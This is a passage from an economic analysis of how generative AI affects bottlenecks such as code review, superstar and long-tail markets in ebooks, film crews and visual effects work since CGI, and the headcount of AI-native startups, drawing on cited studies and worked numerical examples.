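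Other delays have little to do with reading code. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, legal compliance and release procedures, all of which also slowed projects before AI. Customers can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the major app stores since mid-2025 but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months.

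There is less evidence outside software, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its Claude models reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles. Physical work sets firmer limits. An architect with AI can draw many more plans, but every building still needs land, materials and a construction crew.

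### Could AI take over the bottlenecks as well?

Tasks that need people today may not always need them. If the other half of the 100-unit project also became ten times cheaper, the project's total cost would fall from 55 units to 10. In a simulation that Woodruff reports from Chen and Stratton's November version, software output rises by 58 percent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, but by 341 percent if review speeds up as much as coding. Firms therefore have a strong reason to automate review.

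*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to go from the first human review to acceptance. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, and many changes spent less time waiting for human reviewers. The researchers saw no sudden drop in quality.

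Other results are less encouraging. Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Those who used AI for review did not find it easier than others to keep up with the volume. Overloaded teams may be more likely to use AI review, which would hide some of its benefit. In Chen and Stratton's sample, 79 percent of firms had AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing.

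Review can also speed up because people check less. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines, although the code changes did not get smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period. The reviewers may have been right to trust the agents more, but the researchers consider habit under a growing workload more likely. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports, so less careful review is not the general rule. Still, a shorter review queue is weak evidence that AI has removed a bottleneck unless quality also holds up.

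For the economy as a whole, the dispute is mostly about timing. Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87 percent of productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. This implies that past growth came largely from automating one bottleneck after another. In their model, growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone, around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation, with growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation in both their scenarios on past industries, so the scenarios are a poor guide to an AI that learns new tasks faster than any earlier machine. Faster automation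 would shorten the period in which bottlenecks protect jobs, but it would not change how bottlenecks work during that period.

### Could buyers do without them?

Buyers can also spend less on an expensive task by choosing something that needs less of it. Most people who listen to string quartets today listen to recordings. Naked Keynesianism's *Baumol's Cost Disease and Healthcare* (2013) points out that services often get better because manufacturing improves the equipment behind them, as in recording and film. Coey (2025) argues that large productivity gains in one sector create strong incentives to develop substitutes for what the slower sectors sell. Producers can adapt in the same way. A software team can split its work into small changes that take less time to review, and an animation studio can make films without dialogue.

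In the formula, σ is higher when switching is easier, and output has no ceiling if σ is above 1. Past data suggest that σ has not exceeded 1 in the economy as a whole. In the industries Nordhaus studied, customers bought relatively less from the slow-growing sectors, but those sectors' share of the economy still rose. Particular markets can differ, as music did.

However, switching may not help the people whose work is the bottleneck. Four musicians still took as long to play a quartet after recording was invented, but one performance could now reach any number of listeners, so the audience for quartets could grow while the number of paid quartets fell.

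## Who gets the customers when many more people can produce?

Before sound recording, even the most admired string quartet could play to only so many people a year, which left audiences for the others. Recording removed that limit. The economist Sherwin Rosen analyzed the consequences in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) summarizes his view: stars are more talented than other artists, but the differences in success are far greater than those in talent.

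### One recording for everyone

Rosen's theory assumes that serving more customers costs little and that quantity is a poor substitute for quality. Two dull concerts, for example, do not make up for missing a great one.

Suppose a country has ten quartets and 500,000 listeners, each of whom hears one concert a year. Every listener values a concert by the best quartet at €20, one by the second-best at €19, and so on down to €11 for the tenth. Each quartet can play to 50,000 people a year, so all ten sell out. If the tenth charges €10, the best can charge €19, because either ticket leaves the listener €1 better off. The best quartet then takes in €950,000 and the tenth €500,000.

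Now the quartets sell recordings instead, which listeners enjoy just as much and which cost almost nothing to copy. The second-best quartet can cut its price almost to zero, so the best can charge only about €1. At that price everyone buys from the best quartet, which takes in about €500,000, and the other nine sell nothing. The winner earns less than it did from concerts, because the runner-up could now supply everyone too. But recordings can also be sold worldwide, and with 20 million listeners the best quartet earns about €20 million, although its music is worth only 5 percent more to a listener than the runner-up's.

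Real markets are less extreme, mostly because people disagree about what is best. Still, the example shows why generative AI may not spread sales more evenly. Books, songs and software were already cheap to copy. AI makes the first copy cheap too, so more people compete. This doesn't increase the number of winners, because a newcomer who is better than the current star takes the star's customers, and if no newcomer is better, sales hardly change.

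Moshe Adler doubts that talent explains stardom. In his theory, people enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can talk about it with others, so they gain by choosing someone who is already popular. One of several equally good artists can become a star by luck, and a newcomer who is only slightly better will not attract the star's audience. Cheap production is therefore less of a threat to existing stars in Adler's theory than in Rosen's.

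### Cheap entry, expensive quality

The simplest theory of how many firms fit into a market predicts that cheaper production makes room for more of them. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, works through a version in which firms pay a fixed cost to enter, sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to sell. If the market has total sales of S and N firms, each one earns S/N² before its entry cost. Firms keep entering until their number reaches

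√(S / entry cost)

A market with €100 million in sales and an entry cost of €1 million has room for ten firms. If AI cuts the entry cost to €250,000, the market has room for 20, and each firm's share falls from 10 to 5 percent. The number of firms doubles rather than quadruples because additional firms push down the price.

This result may not hold when price competition is fierce. Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, found a large class of markets in which only a limited number of firms can survive, however low the fixed costs are. The quartets are an example, since nine of them would sell nothing even if recording were free.

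The economist John Sutton then asked what happens when firms choose part of their fixed costs. A sunk cost is money a firm can't get back if it fails, such as the budget of a film that nobody watches. It is exogenous if every entrant has to pay roughly the same amount, and endogenous if a firm can win customers from its rivals by spending more, for example on special effects, research or advertising.

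A small model, simpler than Sutton's own, shows the difference. Suppose that copies cost nothing and that firms compete for a fixed amount of sales, S, by spending on quality. A firm that spends twice as much as a rival sells 2^a times as much, where a measures how strongly buyers reward what the money buys. With N equal firms, the most profitable budget for each is

a × S × (N − 1) / N²

and new firms enter as long as they can also cover the entry cost. The table compares a market with a weak response, where doubling the budget brings 41 percent more sales than a rival has (a = 0.5), with one where it brings 138 percent more (a = 1.25).

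| Market | Firms, weak response | Budget of each | Firms, strong response | Budget of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100m in sales, entry costs €1m | 50 | €1.0m | 4 | €23m |
| €400m in sales, entry costs €1m | 200 | €1.0m | 4 | €94m |
| €100m in sales, entry costs €0.25m | 200 | €0.25m | 4 | €23m |

When buyers respond weakly, a market four times as large has four times as many firms, each with the same budget. When they respond strongly, it still has the same four firms, but their budgets are four times as large. A fifth firm never enters, because each of the five would then earn 20% of all sales and spend all of it on quality, leaving nothing for even a tiny entry cost. Lowering the entry cost therefore doesn't change the last row.

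AI can also make quality cheaper. Suppose every euro now buys twice as much animation or design. If all rivals have the tool, none gains on the others, so each still does best with the same budget as before, and the products get more elaborate. If the market also grows, budgets rise. Economists call such a race quality escalation, because rivals spend more and more to win the same customers.

*Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) tested Sutton's theory by comparing American cities. A better restaurant spends more on each meal, so the cost of quality rises with sales. Larger cities had a wider range of restaurants, and each kept a small share of the market. A newspaper pays for its reporting once, however many copies it sells. Newspapers in larger cities were better on average, but the market did not split among more of them. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*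 drew on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where advertising is often the cost that escalates.

Entertainment has often resembled newspapers more than restaurants. Bakker (2015), in *Sunk costs and the dynamics of creative industries*, finds that endogenous sunk costs often led to escalation in entertainment. In recorded music since 1945, they set off a quality race, and incomes among stars became sharply unequal, according to Bakker's *Adopting the rights-based model*. Hollywood has also stayed highly concentrated, although production and distribution now cost much less to set up, according to *How Hollywood survived*.

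Markets split up more easily where tastes vary. A reader of gentle village mysteries may not switch to war novels however much a publisher spends on them, so a big budget wins customers only within its own genre. Small producers also do better where extra money buys little extra quality, and AI may create more markets of this kind. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI assistance sped up professional illustrators' early gains in quality but sharply reduced the return on sustained effort. A significant number accepted a lower final quality to save time. If the same happened to whole firms, *a* would fall and more of them could survive. But a large firm that gets little from more drawing hours can still spend on marketing.

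Cheaper technology can help both small and large producers. Digital recording, storage and distribution lowered costs for small producers, while computer editing gave large ones new special effects to spend money on. Weeds's *Superstars and the Long Tail* combines the two changes in one model of the media industries.

### More authors, more incomes or fewer sales at the top

Predictions that AI will open up creative work often fail to distinguish three outcomes: more people may produce, more people may earn a living from it, or the most successful may lose part of their share. Suppose 1,000 authors share €20 million a year. The top ten earn €1 million each, the next 100 earn €80,000 each, and the other 890 share €2 million. An author needs €30,000 a year to live on. AI then triples the number of authors, while readers' total spending stays the same.

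| Outcome | Authors | Authors who earn a living | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 110 | 50% |
| Newcomers sell very little | 3,000 | 110 | 50% |
| The middle doubles to 200 authors, who earn €40,000 each | 3,000 | 210 | 50% |
| The top ten lose €2m, which the lowest earners share | 3,000 | 110 | 40% |

In the last row, sales have become less concentrated, but no additional authors can live from writing, because the lowest earners still average only about €1,400. In the row above it, nearly twice as many authors earn a living, although the top ten have lost nothing. The number of new books is the same in all three cases.

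### Ebooks since ChatGPT

Books are a good test because a language model can write the entire product. Monthly ebook releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new titles as the busiest month of 2022.

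In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran text samples from 48,193 of these books through an AI detector. The share with AI-written text was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30 percent during 2023, 45 percent during 2024 and over 60 percent during 2025.

They measure a book's popularity by the number of readers who rated it, which tracks sales closely. Books with AI text averaged 5.9 ratings, and the others averaged 81.9. Together with the average for the whole sample, these figures imply that AI books made up about 30 percent of the titles from 2020 to 2025 but received only about 3 percent of the ratings. Part of this gap exists because most AI books are recent and have had less time to find readers. After adjustment for this and for category, AI books still received 61 percent fewer ratings.

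Reimers and Waldfogel compared book categories where releases grew quickly with those where they grew slowly, ranking each month's new books by popularity. Faster growth did not make the top 200 books in a category more popular. Below rank 600, however, 10 percent more releases were associated with about 12 percent more ratings for the book at a given rank. The average book became less popular, but the 800th-ranked book became more popular because many more books were competing for that rank.

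So far, books mostly fit the case in which newcomers sell very little, with some growth in the middle. It is harder to tell whether more authors earn a living, because ratings don't measure income and AI books are cheaper, averaging $7.93 compared with $16.53 for other books. Reimers and Waldfogel mention a writer who has made hundreds of books with AI and reports earning thousands of dollars, which is probably less than $100 a book. Books at the top have lost very little. Even if AI books had taken all their ratings from other books, those books would have lost about 3 percent, though the loss would be larger for 2025 alone.

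In eight smaller categories that Reimers and Waldfogel followed in full, authors who were already publishing before 2023 released more books from 2024 on. Across Amazon, the number and popularity of books without AI text stayed about the same.

Image markets have developed differently. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI images in an online marketplace crowded out the production of other images, even though the many new sellers raised quality and variety. A customer who needs a picture of an office can use any suitable one, while a reader often wants the next book by a particular author. Rosen's condition about quality and quantity implies that this would make illustrators easier to replace than novelists.

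### Attention and the stores that direct it

The time people have for reading, listening and playing does not triple when the number of products does. Suppose each reader looks at 20 new ebooks a month. If 100,000 appear that month, one reader in 5,000 looks at the average book. If 300,000 appear, one in 15,000 does. Readers also narrow the choice using bestseller lists, reviews and familiar names, all of which favor books that already have readers.

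Apps face the same limit. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose after mid-2025, but people did not use new apps any more than before. This also fits the case in which newcomers sell very little.

Something similar happened in video games well before generative AI. Online stores let small developers sell to the whole world without making discs or finding shelf space, and unknown teams produced hits such as Minecraft and Angry Birds. But in 2016 the Rotterdam School of Management described a market report in which the ten best-selling games on many of these stores came increasingly from established publishers. These companies had licensed characters, big marketing budgets and long relationships with the stores' owners. In Sutton's terms, making and distributing a game had become cheaper, so competition shifted to what was still expensive. The report is too old to show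 how AI has affected games, but AI does not obviously make a famous character or a prominent place in a store cheaper.

Stores also have power over who gets noticed, and a very small number of them can control distribution even when hundreds of thousands of authors produce books. The boom in books is largely on Amazon, which has over two thirds of the world's ebook market. Reimers and Waldfogel found no trace of the boom in American copyright registrations, and the number of new ISBNs, the identification numbers that traditional publishers use, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Amazon limits how many books an author can upload per day. It also requires authors to tell it when AI generated the text, but doesn't pass this on to customers. One company's rules thus affect both how many AI books appear and how easily readers can avoid them.

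### What the extra products are worth

Products that few people buy can still be valuable to those few. Economists call the many products with small sales the long tail. A bookshop has room for perhaps a few thousand titles and stocks the ones most likely to sell, while an online store can list millions. Readers with unusual interests are therefore much more likely to find something online, and they are better off even if the bestsellers keep their entire share of sales.

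The size of the benefit depends on how good the additional products are. In a standard model of consumer choice, the logit model, each product has a weight that reflects its appeal, and the value of the whole selection to buyers is proportional to

ln(1 + sum of the weights)

Suppose the weights of the existing books add up to 4. If the number of books triples and the new ones are as appealing as the old, the sum rises to 12 and the value rises by 59 percent. If each new book has only a tenth of the appeal, the sum rises to 4.8 and the value rises by 9 percent. Even in the first case, the value grows by a smaller percentage than the number of books, because a reader who already has a good choice gains less from another book.

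With a more detailed version of this model, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the benefit readers got from new books by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on how similar readers consider different books to be. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, they estimated a long-run gain of a quarter to a half, but for a different period and without using a detector to separate AI books from others. In the most recent abstract, under the new title *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they say only that the gain was modest.

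A modest gain can still matter to many readers. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) points out that much of book sales comes from books of middling quality, including many romances and mysteries, and AI has added titles in this range. How much readers benefit depends on how easily they can ignore the titles they don't want. Star ratings help, since AI books average 4.22 stars and other books 4.46, but a new book has no ratings when it first appears.

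Earlier digital technology seems to have brought larger benefits because nobody can reliably predict which books or songs people will like. Suppose a publisher can issue 100 of the 1,000 manuscripts it receives. Ten of the 1,000 would become bestsellers, but the publisher recognizes only five. If every author can publish, readers also get the five it missed. Joel Waldfogel calls this a random long tail. After Amazon launched its Kindle e-reader and self-publishing service in 2007, many books that began as self-published ebooks became bestsellers. In music, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) found that digitization gave listeners more choice and may have raised quality, since some of the additional songs turned out to be good.

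The hits in this case were new, but sales could still be concentrated in a few books. The five bestsellers that the publisher missed would join the other five at the top, and perhaps push some of them out, while the remaining 895 manuscripts would still have few readers. Who becomes a star would then depend more on luck and talent and less on a publisher's judgment.

AI books have not yet produced such hits in any number, as the unchanged top 200 indicates. One reason is that new authors use AI more. More than 40 percent of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent for established authors. Among established authors, the less successful ones used it more. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the popularity gap between books with and without AI text was just over a third as large. AI therefore appears to make a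 given author's book less popular, but most of the gap comes from differences in which authors use it.

The gap is also narrowing. In the eight smaller categories, AI books had about 11 percent of the popularity of other books in 2023 and 22 percent in 2025. The gap also shrank between books by the same author, so part of the improvement came from AI text that readers liked better. The figures end with books released in 2025, so they are weak evidence of what today's stronger models can write. If AI books become good enough to compete with bestsellers, Rosen's theory predicts that some will replace today's stars, while Adler's predicts that well-known authors will keep most of their readers anyway. Neither theory predicts that sales at the top will spread across many more authors.

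## What happened to film crews and budgets after computer-generated imagery?

Filmmakers went through a similar change a generation before generative AI. Computer-generated imagery (CGI), pictures that artists build and animate on a computer, began largely as a substitute for expensive or dangerous physical effects. It took over much of the work of optical printers, machines that combined several strips of film into one picture. It also let filmmakers show things that no camera could have filmed. Crews grew, though they might have shrunk if computers had only replaced the older effects.

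### Counting the credits

The film researcher Stephen Follows has counted the crew members, excluding actors, that the database IMDb lists for thousands of films. His samples differ in the films and years they cover.

| Films in the sample | Average crew at the start | Average crew at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All 8,095 films released in North American cinemas, 2000–2018 | 185 | 280 |
| Live-action films released there, 2000–2019 | 185 | 335 |
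| The 200 top-grossing films of each year, 1997–2016 | 350 | 620 |

In *Which film jobs are increasing and which are decreasing?*, Follows compared job titles in 7,905 films. The average film had four times as many visual effects workers in 2018 as in 2000. Jobs in optical effects, color timing (adjusting the color of physical film) and negative handling declined most, and camera crews had fewer film loaders. Follows considers the vast majority of digital effects wholly new, though computers replaced some physical effects.

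The growth was probably uneven. Follows's *How many people work on a movie?* reports an average of 276 for 2000 to 2018, almost the same as for 2018 alone. Crews must have grown mostly early in the period or been larger at some point in between. Credits for recent films also take time to appear online, which may be one reason Follows's later count of live-action films ends so much higher.

Most films stayed small. Half of the 8,095 productions credited fewer than 168 people, while 92 productions, or 1.1 percent of the total, accounted for a tenth of all credits, an average of roughly 2,400 names each. Follows also looked at the 50 highest-grossing films of each year from 1994 to 2013, 1,000 in all. They averaged 588 crew members, of whom 156 worked in visual effects, and the longest list, for *Iron Man 3*, had 3,310 names. But 566 of the 1,000 films credited fewer than 500 people.

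The number of films also rose quickly, and most of the added films had very low budgets, as Follows notes in *How has the average Hollywood movie crew changed?*. These small films lower the average crew size, so crews on comparable films probably grew by more than the 51 percent in the first row of the table. The industry thus made more cheap films and used larger crews on expensive ones.

### How much of the growth came from effects?

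Between 1997 and 2016, jobs in post-production, which turns the footage into a finished film, grew by 129 percent among each year's top 200 films, while jobs in planning and shooting grew by 53 percent. If these two groups made up the whole crew, post-production would account for just over half of the 270 people the average film added. Visual effects grew faster than any other department, but post-production also includes sound and editing, so effects alone probably explain less than half of the increase in crew size.

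This part of the growth looks like backfire, because films used more effects labor as the tools improved. But credits record how many people worked on a film, not how many shots they produced. If an artist in 2018 worked twice as fast as one in 2000, a crew four times as large did eight times as much work. If artists worked five times as fast, it did twenty times as much. The credits are consistent with either case, so they show that demand for effects grew faster than artists' productivity, but not how strongly demand responded to a lower price.

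A likely explanation for the extra people who plan and shoot films is that ambitious films need more of nearly everything. A battle with digital soldiers still needs costumes, cameras and trucks. Cheap effects don't directly explain the increase, and cost disease would make these workers more expensive but wouldn't by itself make a film need more of them. Similarly, faster coding created more work for reviewers in software. A few film jobs didn't grow, because one person is enough for a film of any size. The average film had 1.015 cinematographers in 1997 and 1.005 in 2016.

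Rivalry between studios probably added to both kinds of work. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* credits CGI with raising standards for premium films and expanding expensive genres such as science fiction and fantasy. It puts the rise in average Hollywood blockbuster budgets at 30 percent over two decades. That increase is consistent with studios spending more to meet higher quality standards only if the figure is already adjusted for inflation, because American consumer prices rose by more than 30 percent over the same period.

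Crew lists are somewhat better evidence of escalation. Marvel, whose superhero films rely on spectacle, made eight of the ten films with the largest crews. It accounted for 4.3 percent of all credits from 2007 to 2018. But crew lists can't separate rivalry from new demand, because extra visual effects require the same artists whether they bring new people into cinemas or draw them away from another film.

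### Subsidies, cheaper labor and longer credits

Some of the growth may have little to do with better computers. Governments attract film productions with subsidies, such as Malaysia's 30 percent tax break. If a studio gets 30 percent of its costs back, it can make a €143 million film with €100 million of its own money. A subsidy of this size could cover more than the entire rise in blockbuster budgets that McKinsey reports, although it also moves work from one country to another.

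Cheaper labor abroad is a stronger rival explanation for the growth in visual effects specifically, because a studio can send digital files to another country more easily than a film set. Mumbai now has more visual effects workers than any other city, and six of the ten fastest-growing centers for effects and animation are in India, according to VFX Voice's *The Indian VFX Industry* (2026). If an artist abroad costs half as much, the same budget pays for twice as many artists, even if the software hasn't changed.

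Streaming money explains less of the crew growth, because Follows counted films shown in cinemas, and his figures begin years before streaming services commissioned films. It matters more for the later period described in Cartoon Brew's *Animation Jobs in the Age of AI*, when animation had a temporary boom during the pandemic, followed by layoffs when the streaming bubble burst.

Credits themselves have also changed. The average number of producers on a top film rose from 6.1 in 1997 to 11.9 in 2016, and nobody regulates who may use the title. Someone who worked on a film for a day counts as much in a tally of credits as someone who worked on it for a year. Studios often divide a film's effects among several firms, which can lengthen the list of names without adding work.

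There is also an error in the other direction in visual effects, where official credits leave people out because studios often cap the number of names each effects firm can submit. Follows reduced this problem in his sample of the top 200 films by including people IMDb lists as uncredited. Effects crews grew by more than official credits indicate if the caps became stricter over time, and by less if the caps became looser.

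These changes make the exact growth rates uncertain, but they alone are unlikely to have produced a fourfold increase in effects crews. More generous crediting would also have to explain why effects grew so much faster than other departments, and why only physical effects shrank among the top films.

### Busy firms that went bankrupt

Visual effects firms remained financially insecure even as work for effects artists increased. The American company Rhythm and Hues had plenty of work from major studios when it filed for bankruptcy in 2013, shortly before it won an Oscar for *Life of Pi*. *When was the Visual Effects business not in crisis?* (Follows, 2025) attributes the bankruptcy to delayed payments, high overheads and unsustainable contracts. Digital Domain collapsed in 2012 after overextending itself, and LookFX closed in 2014 after losses on *Noah*.

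Pennington, writing for the broadcasting trade publication IBC, describes a business with very thin margins and clients who demand last-minute changes. Suppose a firm agrees to make a film's effects for €10 million and expects to spend €9.5 million. If the director then asks for changes that add 10 percent to its costs and the studio doesn't pay for them, the firm spends €10.45 million and loses €450,000. Taking on more films under such contracts would increase its losses.

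Effects firms had little power to negotiate better terms. According to McKinsey, seven buyers account for 84 percent of American spending on film and television content, while their suppliers are many small producers. McKinsey also finds that film distributors have usually captured most of the value of new production technology. Competition therefore forces an effects firm with faster software to pass much of the saving on to its clients.

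The pattern repeated in February 2025, when Technicolor, which owned the effects companies MPC and The Mill, collapsed. It had struggled with debt, missed deadlines and weak demand after the Hollywood strikes of 2023. More than 440 people lost their jobs in the UK alone.

### What studios have saved with generative AI

Netflix has given the most detail on savings. *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) reports that the company used generative AI on about 300 titles in the first half of the year, mostly in post-production. Co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that 17 minutes of footage made with AI for the documentary series *The American Experiment* took half the time and money of other methods. In 2025, he said that artists with AI tools had finished an effects sequence in the Argentine series *The Eternaut* ten times faster than usual.

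These figures describe selected scenes and come from a company that owns AI tools for filmmakers. The managers McKinsey interviewed reported much smaller gains, of 5 to 10 percent in particular uses. Both sets of figures can be accurate, since the visual effects for one sequence are a small part of the work on a film.

Some of the AI footage replaced nobody on the film. Netflix told shareholders that some productions would have had to leave out key shots and sequences without AI, according to IBC. As with most CGI, the lower price created new demand. Sarandos similarly said that AI had made David Fincher's film *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* possible as well as cheaper (Bryant, 2026, *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher’s ‘Cliff Booth’ Possible*). He said "there's a way bigger business in better movies" than in cheaper ones.

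Sarandos said Netflix, too, would probably put the savings into more content, and the company's content budget could reach $20 billion in 2026, up from $17.1 billion in 2025, according to Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*. However, part of the increase pays for live programs such as boxing matches, which don't need effects artists.

The evidence for films by very small teams is less solid. According to the trade site People Matters, some animation creators report savings of up to 90 percent, the figure Katzenberg predicted in 2023. Industry professionals said that AI was replacing whole layers of production work, such as storyboarding and preparing characters for animation. But several executives told McKinsey that AI output wasn't yet good enough to cause major disruption, and that much of it fell short of the standard for premium productions. The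 savings show that a small team can finish a project cheaply, but not that the result can replace a studio film.

### Artists who still trace by hand

For *The limits of disruption* (July 2026), Narayan, Nairn and colleagues interviewed twelve visual effects practitioners and analyzed 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. The practitioners valued AI mainly for trying out ideas and sketching scenes quickly, and rarely used it in finished images.

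One obstacle was inconsistency. An artist who tested AI for replacing faces got a slightly different face in each shot. The tools also gave artists less control. Effects artists normally keep the parts of an image in separate layers so that they can change the smoke, for example, without touching the actor. The AI tools merged everything into one picture, which made small corrections difficult. Many also worked best at low resolution and discarded information about light and depth that artists need later.

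AI could create work as well as save it. In an earlier manuscript of Narayan and colleagues' study, based on 15 interviews, one practitioner used AI images to win approval for an idea, and other artists then had to rebuild everything properly. Junior artists had heard that AI would take over rotoscoping, the tedious job of tracing an actor frame by frame to separate them from the background. "I'm still just doing roto," one of them said. A more optimistic colleague thought AI could do about 75 percent of that job and leave the rest to a skilled artist.

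The study had twelve self-selected participants, so it can describe obstacles but not how common they are. The interviews are also old by the standards of AI video. Netflix has since put AI footage into many finished productions, but the problems remain. Mohsen Mousavi, an executive at Netflix's effects company Eyeline, said in 2026 that AI models can do 60 to 70 percent of the work, and that the last 30 percent is what matters in film, according to Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*.

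Viewers notice when that last part goes wrong. After early screenings of *Cliff Booth* in November 2026, the filmmaker and critic Patrick Tomasso complained of faces that changed mid-scene and of "goofy physics" (Landymore 2026, *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI*). Three other Netflix films, *Ink*, *Animals* and *14th*, had already drawn accusations of AI use, according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations*. Posts from critics and fans are weak evidence of what most subscribers think. But if audiences avoid films with visible AI, studios will have to pay people to correct it, and will save less than the cost of a raw shot suggests.

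### Has AI reduced employment in effects?

The number of people working in visual effects and animation worldwide rose by 9.3 percent in the second half of 2024 and fell by 7.6 percent in the first half of 2025, according to IBC, which left it up 1 percent over the 12 months. In London it fell by 5.1 percent, partly because Technicolor collapsed. According to Animation Magazine's *VFX & Animation World Atlas 2025 Edition Reveals Global Industry Growth* (2025), the figures come from a study of 120,000 people at 2,450 studios, based on company websites and social media profiles. People who lose a job may be slow to update their profiles, so the count could miss recent losses.

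Overall film employment has fallen much further in some places. California has lost 29.6 percent of its jobs in film, television and sound since late 2022, according to Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), which concludes that AI was not the cause. Los Angeles County lost another 6,700 film and sound jobs in the year to May 2026.

Tabbara (2026) reports in *UK crew unemployment rose as volume of film and TV releases fell* that UK releases of domestic films and television shows fell by 13 percent between 2022 and 2025, and that crews worked at only about half capacity in 2025. This supports Otis College's view, because crews can run out of work when studios make fewer productions, even if each production needs as many people as before.

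Christopher Nichols of the software company Chaos, quoted by Narayan and colleagues, expects "fewer artists per project but more projects in general". So far, the number of projects in the UK has fallen. The decline began before AI video tools were good enough for professional use, so it doesn't refute his forecast, but any savings from AI have not been large enough to reverse it.

AI has created some new work for effects artists. *VFX artists sound the alarm* (Seale, 2026) reports that Meta has hired them to help train its AI systems, and that others in the field fear this will speed up the profession's decline. This new task may not last, since the artists are training the software to do what they do.

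### Why AI may not repeat the history of CGI

CGI created many jobs because it needed skilled operators. A digital creature takes modelers to build it, riggers to give it a movable skeleton, animators, lighting artists, and compositors, who fit it into the filmed picture. Films with more creatures needed more people, even as the software improved. Generative AI can do several of these jobs at once, so a film can contain many more effects without a larger crew.

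Suppose a film employs 40 effects artists. The table shows how many it would need if a new tool made each artist more productive and the director asked for more shots.

| Output per artist | Same number of shots | Four times as many shots | Sixteen times as many shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| Rises tenfold | 4 | 16 | 64 |

A director who wants four times as many shots needs twice the crew in the first row and less than half the crew in the second. The tenfold speed that Netflix reports for *The Eternaut* would match the second row if labor fell as much as time did. Mousavi's estimate lies between the two rows. If AI does 70 percent of the work on every shot and people do the rest at their old speed, each artist can finish 3.3 times as many shots, and the crew shrinks unless the film has at least 3.3 times as many shots as before.

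CGI also didn't replace most of the work on set, and the crews who did that work grew. AI might replace some of it. Netflix already uses AI for crowds and historical battles, and a former studio executive told McKinsey that a production could recreate streets virtually instead of closing parts of a city for a car chase. Most production activity is physical, so replacing work on set could affect more jobs than visual effects do.

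Demand may also be weaker this time. McKinsey projects that the time people spend watching video will level off and that American spending on original content will fall by 2 percent a year, excluding any effect of AI. If total spending stays flat, the industry can use cheaper shots to make more films or more elaborate ones, but it can employ more people only if it spends less on other things or pays each person less.

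The same difference could, however, be an advantage for small producers. An effects film used to require hundreds of specialists, which few companies outside the major studios could afford. McKinsey finds that most of the value of past production technology went to large incumbents, but suggests that AI may be the first technology to bring high production values within reach of people outside those studios, if the tools improve enough. A team of ten could then make a film that looks expensive, though they would still have to find an audience for it.

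## Are firms founded since generative AI smaller?

New firms are a good place to look for AI's effect on headcount because AI tools were already on the market when their founders decided whom to hire, whereas established companies have staff, contracts and habits from before the technology. Startups can also be tracked through investors' databases, which list when they began and how much money they raised, and through employees' LinkedIn profiles, which give a rough count of their staff.

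### AI startups and their peers

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares AI-native startups, which are built around AI from their founding, with other startups. Its main sample is 2,891 companies that went through Y Combinator, an American program that funds and advises very young companies, between 2020 and 2024. About a third described themselves as AI companies. The average AI startup had about 13 workers and the average non-AI startup 42, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. Most of this gap comes from other differences between the two groups. Among startups in the same industry and year, the AI firms were 25 percent smaller.

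In a larger sample of American startups with venture capital, from the PitchBook database, the gap was only 12 percent. These firms did not label themselves, so Kim and Koning used software to classify them from their descriptions. The accuracy figure in Buteau's *The rise of the AI native firm* implies that, given one AI firm and one other firm, the software gave the AI firm the higher probability of being an AI firm about 81 percent of the time. Its mistakes may partly explain the smaller gap, because misclassified firms make the two groups look more alike.

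Investors valued the AI firms about as highly as the others, even though the AI firms had fewer employees. A company with a quarter fewer people and the same valuation is worth a third more per employee. But valuations reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what a company produces. In the PitchBook sample, AI firms were worth 76 percent more per employee, while a 12 percent smaller headcount would by itself raise value per employee by only 14 percent. The rest of the difference may come from better prospects or from investors' enthusiasm for AI companies in general.

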